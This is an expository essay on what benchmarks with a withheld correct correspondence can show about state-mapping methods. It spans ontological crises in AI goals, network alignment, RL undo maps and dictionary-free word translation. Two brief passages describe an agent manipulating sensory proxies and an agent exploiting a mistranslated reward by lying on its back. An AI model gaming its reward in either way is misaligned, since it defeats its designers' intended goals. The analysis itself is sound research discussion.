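# What benchmarks with a hidden known correspondence can certify about methods later used without one

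## Testing a method on a correspondence its designers know

An artificial agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world but its goal still refers to states of the old model. The goal ranks only the old states, so the agent needs a rule that matches new states with old ones before it can plan again. Other fields need such rules too. A bilingual dictionary matches the words of two languages, and a biologist who measures a tissue with two instruments has to work out which cells in one data set correspond to which in the other. Researchers have built many methods that search for matching rules automatically. They usually test a method on a case where they know the correct match but hide it from the method, then use the method where nobody knows the match. It is not obvious how much success in the test shows about the method's accuracy in use.

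### A goal and two models

Peter de Blanc named the problem and first treated it formally in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He represented an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the agent's model, with higher numbers for better states. In one of his examples, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms at all, leaving the utility function without the input it needs. Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with modern particle physics. The utility function then receives inputs of the wrong type, and the program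 crashes.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and sensory signals are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He instead looked for a systematic way to carry the utility function over to the new model.

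De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite set of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the present state, and the next state produces a sensor reading, again with fixed probabilities. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, share the same actions and possible sensor readings, because de Blanc treats these as fixed features of the agent's body. The method searches for a function φ that takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new utility of a state is then the average old utility under that distribution, written U∘φ.

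To choose φ, de Blanc required that either model should be able to simulate the other. Take a state of O₁, translate it into O₀ with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with a second function ψ. The outcome should be close to what O₁ predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should predict similar sensor readings. Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the two models' transition probabilities under action x, and A₀ and A₁ for their sensor probabilities, all as matrices. The method minimises

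Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The names of the states play no part.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. It matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, matched the second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and split the middle square almost evenly between those two. The translated utility was 1 on the right-hand square and 0 elsewhere, which agreed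 with his intuition. The old model has no state for the middle square, so the translation loses some information. If a belief that the agent is on that square is translated into the old model and back, only about 28% of the probability returns to it.

De Blanc presented this work as a first step. The procedure is ad hoc by his own account, and too slow for large models. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because the choice of a model raises so many philosophical questions. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen that divergence.

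### The form of the inference

The corridor example had no answer key, so De Blanc judged the result by whether it looked sensible, and he allowed that standing one step short of the right end might also be defensible, at a stretch. A designer can create an answer key by taking one model, scrambling the names of its states, keeping a record of the scrambling, and giving the method both versions.

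Crawford and Milenković (2014), in *GREAT*, tested network alignment methods, which match the nodes of one network with the nodes of another. Biologists use such matches to transfer knowledge about the proteins of a well-studied species to a poorly studied one. Crawford and Milenković took a network of 1,004 yeast proteins and 8,323 interactions and made five altered copies by adding less reliable interactions, increasing the total by 5% to 25%. They then used alignment methods to match the original with each copy. They knew the correct match because every copy contains the same proteins.

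The following terms apply to this case and to very different ones. The *source* is the description that already has the goal, meaning or label, and the *target* is the description that has to receive it. A *correspondence*, or state mapping, is a rule that matches states, words, cells or variables in one description with those in the other. An *internal score*, such as de Blanc's sum of divergences, is the quantity that a method optimises or reports without access to the true correspondence. A *hidden-correspondence benchmark* is a test whose designers know the right correspondence, withhold it from the method and use it only for scoring. *Use without a known correspondence* means applying the method where nobody can check its output against the right match.

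The inference from the benchmark to the use then runs as follows.

1. Designers choose pairs of descriptions whose correspondence they know, and withhold it.
2. The method proposes a map for each pair, with only its internal score to guide it.
3. The designers compare the proposed maps with the withheld ones and find that they mostly agree.
4. Somebody runs the method on a new pair, for which nobody knows the correspondence, and obtains a map with a similarly good internal score.
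5. That person concludes that the new map is probably right as well.

Everything up to step 4 is a matter of record. Step 5 needs two further premises. One is that a right correspondence exists for the new pair. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a case where this is doubtful. An agent has the goal of making diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, in a model where atoms are basic. It then learns nuclear physics and finds that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons. Whether those atoms still count as carbon for its goal depends partly on what its designers value, so comparing the two models may not settle it. A benchmark made by scrambling doesn't raise this difficulty, because the scrambling defines the right answer.

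The other premise is that whatever allowed the method to succeed on the tested pairs is also present in the new one. Network alignment shows how this premise can fail. *Pairwise versus multiple network alignment* (2017) compared methods on one set of networks with a known true mapping and four real sets without one. Correct matches couldn't be counted on the real sets, so the comparison used whether matched proteins had similar entries in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what proteins do. In *Data-driven network alignment* (2020), Gu and Milenković then examined the assumption behind most of the methods, that proteins with similar positions in their networks have related functions. They found that functionally related proteins were only marginally more similar in position than proteins picked at random. They suggest this is because interactions are missing from the data and because evolution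 rewires networks as genes duplicate, mutate or disappear. The altered yeast copies had extra interactions but no missing ones, and no evolution separated them from the original. Shared function is a proxy for the true match, so the finding does not directly measure how many matches were wrong, but it does cast doubt on whether the maps serve the purpose biologists wanted them for.

People draw the same inference in at least six other fields. In reinforcement learning, researchers rotate or recolour what an agent observes and test whether a method can undo the change. Machine translation researchers hold back a dictionary. Biologists measure the same cells in two ways and hide the pairing, and researchers studying lost scripts try their programs on scripts that scholars can already read. In causal discovery, researchers simulate data from a causal diagram they drew themselves. Language model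 researchers plant a fact or a habit in a model and see whether an investigator can find it.

### Three things a score can measure

A method's reported score of 95% may refer to the correctness of the map itself, the performance of whoever uses the map, or the method's internal score. Only the designers of a benchmark can measure the map's correctness. Crawford and Milenković call this node correctness, the percentage of nodes that the method sends to their true partners. They also report a measure of edge conservation, the percentage of interactions that survive the matching, which anyone can compute without an answer key. They point out that the two measures can differ widely. If every node in a group is joined to every other, any matching of the group with a copy of itself conserves all the edges, but only one matching is correct.

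Task performance is different from both a map's correctness and its internal score. *Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) fits a map by minimising an internal score called the undo discrepancy, without any reward from the target task. It then reports the average reward that an agent earns when it acts through the map. An agent can earn full reward with a map that is wrong in places the task never tests, and a map that is wrong everywhere can still have a perfect internal score.

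### Symmetry, and a ring of four states

The reason is *symmetry*, a relabelling of states that leaves everything the method can observe unchanged. For networks, *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (Sánchez García, 2018) defines a symmetry as a reordering of the nodes that preserves which nodes are connected.

Suppose a source model has four states in a ring (1 is next to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1), with the reward on state 3. The target is the same ring without the state names. The method is given only which states are neighbours, and has to work out where the reward belongs in the target. Eight relabellings preserve the ring, four of them rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections, and all eight give a perfect internal score. A method that picks among them at random finds the exact map 1 time in 8. It puts the reward on the right state 1 time in 4, because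 the reflection that swaps only 2 and 4 places state 3 correctly, as the correct map does.

A cleverer method would do no better at finding the exact map. Cullina and Kiyavash (2016), in *Improved Achievability and Converse Bounds for Erdős-Rényi Graph Matching*, explain why for networks in general. Combining the true match with any symmetry produces another match with no errors. *Attributed Graph Alignment* (2021) shows that even the best possible estimator finds the exact map with a probability of at most 1 divided by the number of symmetries.

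More information helps only if it breaks a symmetry. If both models had an action named "clockwise", that would rule out the four reflections, and the method would find the exact map 1 time in 4. Two features broke the symmetry in De Blanc's corridor. Its two actions kept their names, and its sensors distinguished the left end from the right, so his method could not put the goal at the wrong end and still score well.

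Attaching a fifth state to state 1 of the ring leaves only two possible relabellings: the correct one, and one that swaps states 2 and 4. State 5 is the only state with a single neighbour, which identifies it, then state 1, and then state 3 opposite state 1. A reward on state 3 is now always placed correctly, even when the map is wrong.

| | Plain ring, reward on 3 | Ring with fifth state, reward on 3 | Ring with fifth state, reward on 2 |
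|---|---|---|---|
| Maps with a perfect internal score | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of the exact map | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of placing the reward correctly | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average share of states placed correctly | 1/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The same problem arises with data that vary continuously, such as images. The program CycleGAN learns to translate one kind of image into another without matched examples. Its training favours translations that resemble the target collection and that return the original image when translated back. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that CycleGAN's perfect solutions correspond one to one with the symmetries of the data, so translating back rules out none of them. They also had the program translate a domain into itself, where the right answer is to change nothing, and showed that it can learn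 a different map.

A correspondence is *identifiable* when the available data, together with stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. Matching the overall distributions of two collections is not enough, because nearly any continuous distribution has symmetries. A bell curve, for instance, looks the same when flipped about its mean. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) give an example with images of digits, where such a flip turns a 4 into a rotated 3. They prove that one known pair can settle the entire map, provided that each feature of the source influences the target in a sufficiently distinctive pattern. In the plain ring, knowing where state 1 belongs still leaves 2 and 4 interchangeable, just as the fifth state did, so a second pair, such as the one for state 2, is needed. The theorem can manage with one pair because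 it requires distinctive patterns of influence. That is a condition on the true map, so a benchmark's designers can check it, but somebody who does not know the true map has to argue that it holds.

### What the ring teaches about benchmarks

A test may contain an asymmetry that the real use lacks. Suppose designers test a method on the ring with a fifth state, and their users then apply it to the plain ring. The method places the reward correctly every time in the test but 1 time in 4 in use, although its internal score is perfect in both.

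This risk is acute for benchmarks built from random networks. Cullina and Kiyavash cite a theorem that large random networks, unless they are very sparse or very dense, almost surely have no symmetry beyond the trivial one. But MacArthur, Sánchez-García and Anderson (2007), in *On Automorphism Groups of Networks*, counted about 5 × 10¹⁵² symmetries in the United States power grid, a network of 4,941 nodes, and many more in the internet. They trace much of this to growth, because networks that add one node at a time develop branches, and identical branches at the same fork are interchangeable. No method therefore has a realistic prospect of recovering the exact map of the power grid from structure alone. The practical harm may still be modest, because most of these symmetries combine small local swaps and leave a large core of nodes fixed. Anyone can also count the symmetries in advance without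 knowing the true correspondence, and Sánchez García did so in seconds for networks of several million nodes. Near-symmetries are harder to guard against, because a wrong map worsens the internal score only slightly and noise in the data can hide the difference.

Designers sometimes supply the missing asymmetry themselves. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) presents a method for an agent to imitate an expert with a different body by comparing distances within the expert's behaviour with distances within its own. The method recovers the best behaviour only up to isometries, which are changes such as reflections that preserve all distances. In practice, running it several times from different random starting points produces a run that works. Choosing that run requires a way to tell good behaviour from bad in the agent's own setting, which nobody has if the correspondence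 was the only means of transferring the goal.

The ring also shows that an agent can get a full task score with a wrong map. Suppose the agent starts on state 5 and the reward is on state 3. It must pass through state 1 and then go round one side of the ring. If the map swaps states 2 and 4, the agent takes the other side, arrives after the same number of steps and collects the full reward. Average reward over a thousand runs would not reveal the error. But if someone reuses the map for a goal on state 2, the agent goes to state 4 every time. Designers who know the correct correspondence can catch the error by checking the map state by state, or by moving the reward to state 2 and rerunning the test.

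## Agents whose observations were changed by a known transformation

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy, a rule that picks an action for each observation in order to earn reward. The policy can stop working when the observations change, even if the world stays the same. For instance, a robot trained in a simulator may have real sensors that report its speed along different axes. It then needs a correspondence between the real and simulated readings. Researchers can easily build a hidden-correspondence benchmark for this problem by transforming a simulated task's observations with a formula they choose.

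### How LUMOS finds the map

Mahajan and colleagues call their method LUMOS, short for "Learning to Undo by Matching Observation Statistics". It starts from a source task, where the agent already has a good policy and can practise freely. The target task is the same except for what the agent observes. In a situation s the agent observes φ_S(s) in the source and φ_T(s) in the target. They assume that some function U★, the *undo map*, turns every target observation into the source observation of the same situation:

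φ_S(s) = U★(φ_T(s))

An agent that knew U★ could apply it to each new observation, let the old policy choose the action, and earn the same reward as before. LUMOS has to find U★ from a limited number of steps in the target, where it receives no rewards.

It does this by running the same list of actions in both tasks, without reacting to the observations. The two tasks have the same dynamics, actions and starting conditions, so the situation after five steps, say, has the same probability distribution in both. The target observations at that step, once passed through U★, must therefore have the same distribution as the source observations. The internal score of a candidate map U, the undo discrepancy, is the amount by which it misses this standard:

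D(U) = Eₐ Σₕ d( Sₕ(a), U(Tₕ(a)) )

Here a is a random action sequence, h is the step, and Sₕ(a) and Tₕ(a) are the source and target observations at that step. The distance d is the sum of the differences between the two distributions' means, variances and higher moments. For bounded data, it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

The algorithm has six steps.

1. Draw a sequence of actions, usually much shorter than a full episode.
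2. Run it many times in the source and compute the mean and higher moments of the observations at each step.
3. Run it a few times in the target.
4. Pass the target observations through the current map and compute the same statistics.
5. Adjust the map to shrink the difference, and return to step 1.
6. When the budget is used up, attach the map to the source policy.

In practice LUMOS matches only the first one or two moments of each feature separately. A perfect score therefore no longer proves that the distributions agree, since two features could each have the right mean and variance but the wrong correlation. Using many different action sequences compensates for much of this weakness, because a wrong map would have to give the right averages after every sequence.

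LUMOS receives no paired states, but the shared actions provide something close to them. Each step of each sequence yields a source average and a corresponding target average. The named actions in de Blanc's corridor helped his method in a similar way.

### The linear case

Suppose an agent pushes a puck around a table and observes its velocity to the east and to the north. In the target task, the axes are turned by 45 degrees. Some pushes to the east give an average velocity of (3, 0) in the source and about (2.1, 2.1) in the target, so a map from target to source observations must send (2.1, 2.1) to (3, 0). Turning the axes back does this, but so does turning them back and then swapping north and south. Pushes to the north distinguish the two maps, because the correct one turns the resulting target velocity into (0, 3), as in the source, while the mirrored one gives (0, −3).

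Mahajan and colleagues prove a theorem for undo maps that are linear, as this one is. It applies to features that describe a state and an action together, and it rests on these assumptions:

- The two tasks differ only in their features, and a linear map with bounded rows connects them.
- In the source, the best achievable future reward after any action is a weighted sum of the features, and the agent knows the weights.
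- The agent can obtain the average source features for any action sequence. (An estimate would do, but exact averages simplify the proof.)
- Features and rewards are bounded.

The agent runs one action sequence n times in the target and fits the map by least squares. If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected reward of the resulting policy falls short of the best possible by at most about

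√( H / (n λ) ) · √( d_T + 2 log(3d_S/δ) )

where H is the length of an episode and d_S and d_T are the numbers of source and target features. The quantity λ measures how thoroughly the action sequence varies the target features. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from their averages at each step. If the puck only ever moves east, λ is zero and the bound is useless, which is correct, because the mirrored map then fits as well as the true one. With a good sequence λ is around 1/d_T, and the shortfall is around d_T√(H/n). Learning from scratch under the same assumption about rewards can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d_T or H.

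In this setting a positive λ makes the map identifiable, and a user can estimate λ from target data alone. Checking that the source and target have the same dynamics is harder. Suppose the real table has more friction, so that the puck always moves 10% more slowly than in the source. The best linear map then turns the axes back and stretches every velocity by 11%. It matches the source averages perfectly on both old and new action sequences, but the puck speeds it gives are always too high.

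### The tests

The experiments go beyond the linear case. Five of the source tasks are simulated control problems in which the agent moves a jointed body (Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant) or balances a pole on a cart (CartPole). Two are simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders.

| Change to the observations | Tasks | Form of the learned map |
|---|---|---|
| Axes turned by 45 degrees | Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Ant | One linear layer |
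| Ten sensor readings in place of each one | Control tasks including Ant | One linear layer |
| Polar coordinates in place of Cartesian | HalfCheetah, Ant | Two hidden layers of 64 units |
| Pixels in place of sensor readings | CartPole | One hidden layer of 16 units |
| Colour in place of greyscale | Breakout, Space Invaders | One linear layer |
| Pixels in place of labelled maps of the objects | Breakout | One hidden layer of 2,048 units |

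Mahajan and colleagues averaged every result over five random seeds. LUMOS did better than learning from scratch in every task, and often came close to the best achievable reward with a tenth of the samples. The Ant rotation, for example, used at most 600 sequences of 27 actions with three target runs each, or 48,600 steps, whereas learning such a task from scratch typically takes millions. LUMOS also beat two transfer methods that do receive rewards in the target. One continues training the source policy, and the other learns a model of rewards and dynamics in the source and uses it to guide learning in the target. Both ran with their default settings, while LUMOS had a network chosen for each task.

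Some of the transformations change less than their names suggest. The HalfCheetah rotation changes only the torso's position and velocity, not the joint readings. The polar version of Ant changes only one pair of angular velocities. LUMOS still has to learn that the other readings are unchanged, but that is easy to learn.

In the ten-sensor test, each reading is the original value multiplied by a weight, plus an offset. The weights sum to one and the offsets to zero, so adding the readings recovers the original value. If the weights and offsets stay fixed, as the description suggests, any single reading with a non-zero weight would also recover it. Many undo maps are then exact, and because the readings are redundant, the theorem's λ is zero. This is harmless in the test because all the exact maps agree on every observation the sensors can produce, but they would disagree if one sensor later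 broke.

### What the designers settled in advance

The tests had a right answer because the designers made the target from the source, but in the CartPole test they also had to change the source task to ensure this. The images are centred on the cart, so they don't show where the cart is or how fast it moves. The designers therefore removed those two variables from the source task as well. Otherwise, the source policy would have needed two numbers that can't be computed from the image. Making this correction requires knowing which parts of the old description can be computed from the new one, and that knowledge is already part of the correspondence.

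The dynamics were also certain to match, a guarantee that an agent in an ontological crisis lacks. De Blanc, too, assumed that the old and new models share their actions, but an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics might also have to redescribe what its actions do. Somebody would then have to match the actions before LUMOS could run the same action sequence in both models.

The designers could also measure the true reward in the target, which makes the comparison with other methods trustworthy because it did not rely on the undo discrepancy. But the reward does not directly measure whether the map is correct. For a 45-degree rotation, Mahajan and colleagues could have compared the learned matrix with the true one entry by entry, but they report only rewards.

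### Stopping at near-source performance

Mahajan and colleagues also used the target reward to decide when to stop LUMOS. They stopped it early when it reached "near-source performance" and extended its final result as a flat line to larger sample budgets. They did not use the reward to fit the map, but a user without target rewards could not apply this stopping rule.

Such a user would not know when to stop collecting data, and would probably collect more than they need, judging by the graphs. With a tenfold advantage over learning from scratch, they could waste a good deal of data and still come out ahead. Drawing the line flat also assumes that more data would not have made the policy worse. That assumption looks safe on CartPole with pixels, where results are available at several budgets: the average reward was 86 after 12,500 target steps, 114 after 25,000, 115 after 37,500 and 119 after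 50,000. A user could instead set aside some action sequences and stop when the undo discrepancy on them no longer falls. Mahajan and colleagues don't report how closely the discrepancy follows the reward, which this user would most need to know.

The choice of network raises a similar problem. The designers knew they had applied a rotation, for which a single linear layer is the right choice. Someone facing an unknown change of sensors would have to choose between a linear layer and a network with 2,048 hidden units without knowing the transformation.

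### Good internal scores with wrong maps

*Transfer RL via the Undo Maps Formalism* (Gupta, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of an undo map and measured the map's error. The researchers had an agent cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, then rotated the grid by 90 degrees for the target task. Their method compared whole paths through the grid using the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. They used the true rotation only to score the map.

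The outcome depended on the source policy. With a policy that always took the same route along the edges, the Wasserstein distance fell during training, as intended, but the map's error stopped improving and the agent never reached the goal. With a policy that wandered over much of the grid, the method recovered the map well, even when that policy was bad at the task. The first result shows in an experiment the same problem as the puck that only moves east. The internal score improved while the map stayed wrong, and the failure was visible only in the comparison with the withheld answer and in the target reward.

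In another experiment, the policy could change along with the map. The agent then succeeded even with demonstrations that kept to the edges. It could solve this task without a map that was reliable elsewhere in the grid.

Zhu, Dai and Celiktutan (2024), in *Cross Domain Policy Transfer with Effect Cycle-Consistency*, describe a related failure in methods that learn from unpaired data, many of which use the same two training objectives as CycleGAN. A map can meet both objectives perfectly and still send each state to the one a step after its correct match, because translating back undoes the shift. To prevent this, Zhu et al. require a translated action to have the same effect as the original, such as moving a gripper from left to right.

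The method in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, by which an agent imitates an expert with a different body, has yet another blind spot. It minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, whose square is

min Σ | d_E(x, x′) − d_A(y, y′) |² u(x, y) u(x′, y′)

In this sum, x and x′ are points in the expert's behaviour, y and y′ are points in the imitator's, d_E and d_A measure distances within each, and u(x, y) is how strongly the match pairs x with y. No term compares x with y directly. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends this distance when such a comparison would be meaningless, and mentions using a few known pairs as an alternative.

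The theorem behind the method requires maps between the two state spaces and between the two action spaces that preserve distances, rewards, dynamics and starting conditions. Even when such maps exist, the imitator's policy may differ from an optimal one by a distance-preserving transformation, which can make it perform badly. In one test, a simulated walker imitating a running cheetah ran forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. The paper's first test could not have exposed this problem because it used a mirrored maze in which every policy that preserved the distances of an optimal policy was itself optimal.

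### When two tasks can be aligned

LUMOS requires an exact map, but many pairs of tasks match only in part. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) defines a looser correspondence. It calls a map from task X to task Y a *reduction* if it meets two conditions. First, a state-action pair in X maps to an optimal pair in Y only if it is optimal in X, and every optimal pair in Y has a pair in X that maps to it. Second, for pairs that map to optimal ones, acting and then mapping gives the same state as mapping and then acting. Two tasks are *alignable* if a reduction exists in at least one direction. Several states of X may map to one state of Y, so an arm with many joints can match a simpler one if the task doesn't need the extra joints.

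They prove that a reduction can carry an optimal policy from Y to X, and they prove a partial converse. Suppose a pair of state and action maps produces an optimal policy in X, and that policy's transitions, translated into Y, have the same distribution as those of an optimal policy in Y. Then, under some further conditions, the state map belongs to a reduction.

That guarantees a reduction, but not always the intended one. If the puck's only task is to go east, the mirrored map is also a valid reduction. Kim and colleagues therefore train on several tasks at once and look for a map that works for all of them. Adding a task that requires going north rules out the mirrored map. When the two agents share more tasks, fewer wrong maps fit them all, so the map that is found is more likely to work for a new task.

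For the simplest pairs, they knew the true map and measured how far each learned map was from it. Between two pendulum tasks, their method had an average error of 0.057, against 0.72 for the best competing method. Between two views of a two-joint arm, the errors were 0.092 and 5.12. These results are better evidence about the map than a reward would be, though they cover only small systems and depend on demonstrations from both agents.

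Earlier, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, matched learned features instead of whole states. They took two robot arms that had already learned some of the same skills, paired the states the arms reached at the same moment of a shared skill, and used the pairs to learn a common set of features. A four-link arm then learned to press a button by following a three-link arm's features, with almost perfect success after 7 rounds of training. Without transfer, it had no success in 75 rounds. Translating states directly helped much less, which they attribute to the lack of a complete correspondence between different bodies. The four-link arm also received the task's own reward, which could correct a bad match. They note that when the pairs are imperfect, guidance from the other arm can interfere once the policy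 is good.

### Tests where no exact map exists

Mahajan and colleagues blanked out random pixels in the CartPole images, or sometimes showed the previous observation instead of the current one. No fixed map from the current image can fully undo either change.

| Damage to the images | Average reward after 12,500 target steps | After 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 ± 18 | 119 ± 4 |
| 5% of pixels blank | 79 ± 12 | 107 ± 13 |
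| 10% of pixels blank | 70 ± 21 | 91 ± 14 |
| 1% of observations repeated | 91 ± 10 | 112 ± 6 |
| 10% of observations repeated | 48 ± 13 | 58 ± 11 |
| 5% blank and 1% repeated | 74 ± 17 | 99 ± 19 |

The method tolerates a little damage, but it loses half its reward when 10% of observations are repeated, and four times as much data barely helps. Part of that loss may not come from the map, because a controller that sometimes sees an old image would drop the pole more often even with the best possible map. A comparison with such a map would have separated the two causes. Repeated observations are also a mild form of the problem, because each damaged image still corresponds to a true state that the designers know.

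In harder cases there may be no correct map to compare the learned one with. Kim and colleagues matched a simulated four-link snake with a three-link one, and a three-jointed arm with a two-jointed one. They acknowledge that an exact reduction may not exist, so they could not report an error for these maps and instead checked whether the maps made sense. The snake map matched two neighbouring joints of the longer snake to the two joints of the shorter one, and it preserved the rhythm of the wiggle. They also tested how well the two-jointed arm could reach new targets by imitating the three-jointed one, and found translated demonstrations about as useful as the arm's own. In *Cross-Domain Policy Transfer by Representation Alignment via Multi-Domain Behavioral Cloning*, Watahiki, Iwase and colleagues (2024) gave up exact translation for such cases, arguing that a legged robot's walk cannot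 be perfectly translated for a robot without legs. Their method trains a single policy on features that both robots share, which leaves success at the task as the main evidence for methods of this kind.

Two papers from 2026 use information from the target to make up for this. In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that even two tasks with the same structure may be matched in infinitely many ways. Their method adds a few expert demonstrations in the target, sometimes only one.

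Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics*, judge a map using rewards from the target. They start from the source agent's estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. They count a map as good if the estimate for a translated state and action equals the reward the target gives plus the discounted estimate for the next step. When no map achieves this, their method relies more on what it learns in the target, so a poor match does little damage. The measure shows whether the source's estimates are useful in the target, which is what a user of the method wants to know, but it doesn't distinguish between maps that differ only by swapping states of equal value.

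Both methods need somebody who can recognise good behaviour in the target. Robot engineers can often do this, but an agent can't if its goal is defined only in terms of its old model.

### Carrying over a goal instead of a policy

LUMOS carries over a policy, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis needs to carry over a goal. A less accurate map is enough for a policy, because the agent keeps doing what it did before. The map has to be accurate only for the situations that this behaviour leads to, and even there an error is harmless if it doesn't change the agent's action.

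If the agent instead translates a reward and then looks for the behaviour that maximises it, it will explore situations that the old policy never reached. Suppose an undo map for HalfCheetah, fitted on ordinary running, translates the readings of a body lying on its back into those of a very fast run. The old policy might never expose this error, but an agent that maximises translated speed would have an incentive to lie on its back, since doing so would earn a very high translated reward. Designers could detect the failure only by scoring the agent with the true reward.

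The danger is smaller if the map is accurate everywhere. If the translated reward is within ε of the true reward in every situation, the policy that maximises the translated reward loses at most 2Hε of true reward over an episode of H steps. A linear map with small errors guarantees this bound when the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features, but a neural network fitted on a limited set of action sequences does not.

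One advantage of translating a reward is that the two agents need not share their actions once the map is known. But the map has to cover more situations. For HalfCheetah and Ant, Mahajan and colleagues took the action sequences from the source policy, so the data came mostly from situations that matter for running. They suggest that mixing in random sequences would make the procedure independent of the task, but they did not test whether a map learned for one goal would work for another.

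## Translating words and embeddings without a dictionary

LUMOS found its map because an agent could take the same actions in both tasks. A program that matches English words with Italian ones, using only separate collections of text in each language, has no equivalent of those shared actions. Several programs can still match the words, at least for some pairs of languages. Researchers score the matches against a bilingual dictionary that they withhold from the programs.

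### Two clouds of words

An *embedding* represents a word as a list of numbers, often 300, that give its position in a space with that many dimensions. A program computes the positions from a large amount of text, placing words close together if they appear in similar contexts. The axes have no fixed meaning, so the coordinates of "cat" in an English embedding can't be compared directly with those of "gatto" in an Italian one.

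In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the clouds of points for different languages nevertheless have similar shapes. With 5,000 word pairs from a dictionary, they fitted a linear map that carried one cloud onto the other. Later researchers got better results by allowing only maps that preserve all distances, which means rotations and reflections. If the columns of X and Y hold the positions of the known pairs, the best such map W minimises

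‖WX − Y‖

and a standard calculation, the Procrustes solution, finds it in one step.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the 5,000 pairs. Their method has three steps.

1. Two programs compete. One, the discriminator, learns to tell mapped source words from real target words, while the other adjusts W to fool it. When the discriminator does badly, the two clouds overlap.
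2. Among the most frequent words, the method picks out pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours under W. It treats them as a dictionary and computes a new W with the Procrustes solution.
3. It translates each word x into the target word y with the highest value of 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y). Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Subtracting r penalises "hubs", words that lie close to a great many others.

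The first step can succeed only if the clouds have no symmetries, such as a rotation that maps the Italian cloud onto itself. Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler start that matched only the clouds' first two moments, but it failed. LUMOS succeeded with one or two moments, but it had a separate pair of averages for every step of every action sequence, whereas here there is one pair of clouds. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, made a start from second moments work by following it with repeated rounds of matching.

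The test used 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 candidate translations for each word. The method's first choice was right for 81.7% of words translated from English into Spanish and 74.0% into German. A map fitted on 5,000 dictionary words scored slightly lower for these languages, at 81.4% and 73.5%, but did better for Russian (51.7% against 44.0%) and Chinese (42.7% against 32.5%).

### Choosing a run without the dictionary

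Without a dictionary, researchers can't check which settings or stage of training gave the best map, so Conneau and colleagues chose using a score that didn't require one. They used each map to translate the 10,000 most frequent source words, then averaged the cosine similarity between each mapped word and its supposed translation.

They then compared this score with translation accuracy during training and found a close correlation. It tracked translation accuracy better than the Wasserstein distance did, and an earlier team's criterion, which looked for sharp drops in the discriminator's accuracy, did not track it at all. Comparing the scores required a dictionary, since all of them sound reasonable in advance. The evidence for this score therefore comes entirely from languages that have dictionaries. Even Esperanto, which Conneau and colleagues chose as an example of a language with few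 translated texts, had an online lexicon to score against.

The texts also made the task easier. For English to Italian, accuracy without a dictionary was 45.1% with embeddings from general web pages and 66.2% with embeddings from Wikipedia. The map fitted on a dictionary improved by a similar amount, 18.8 percentage points. Conneau and colleagues attribute only about two of those points to a better embedding algorithm and suggest that the rest came from the similar statistics of Wikipedia's language editions, which cover many of the same subjects. This similarity is a shortcut, a cue to the right answer that real uses may lack, because a little-studied language may have only a small Wikipedia or none.

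### Other languages, other texts, another algorithm

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the same method on languages its designers had not tried, mostly ones with many word endings. For comparison, they ran the refinement step alone, starting from words spelled identically in both languages.

| Language pair | No known pairs | Starting from identical spellings |
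|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

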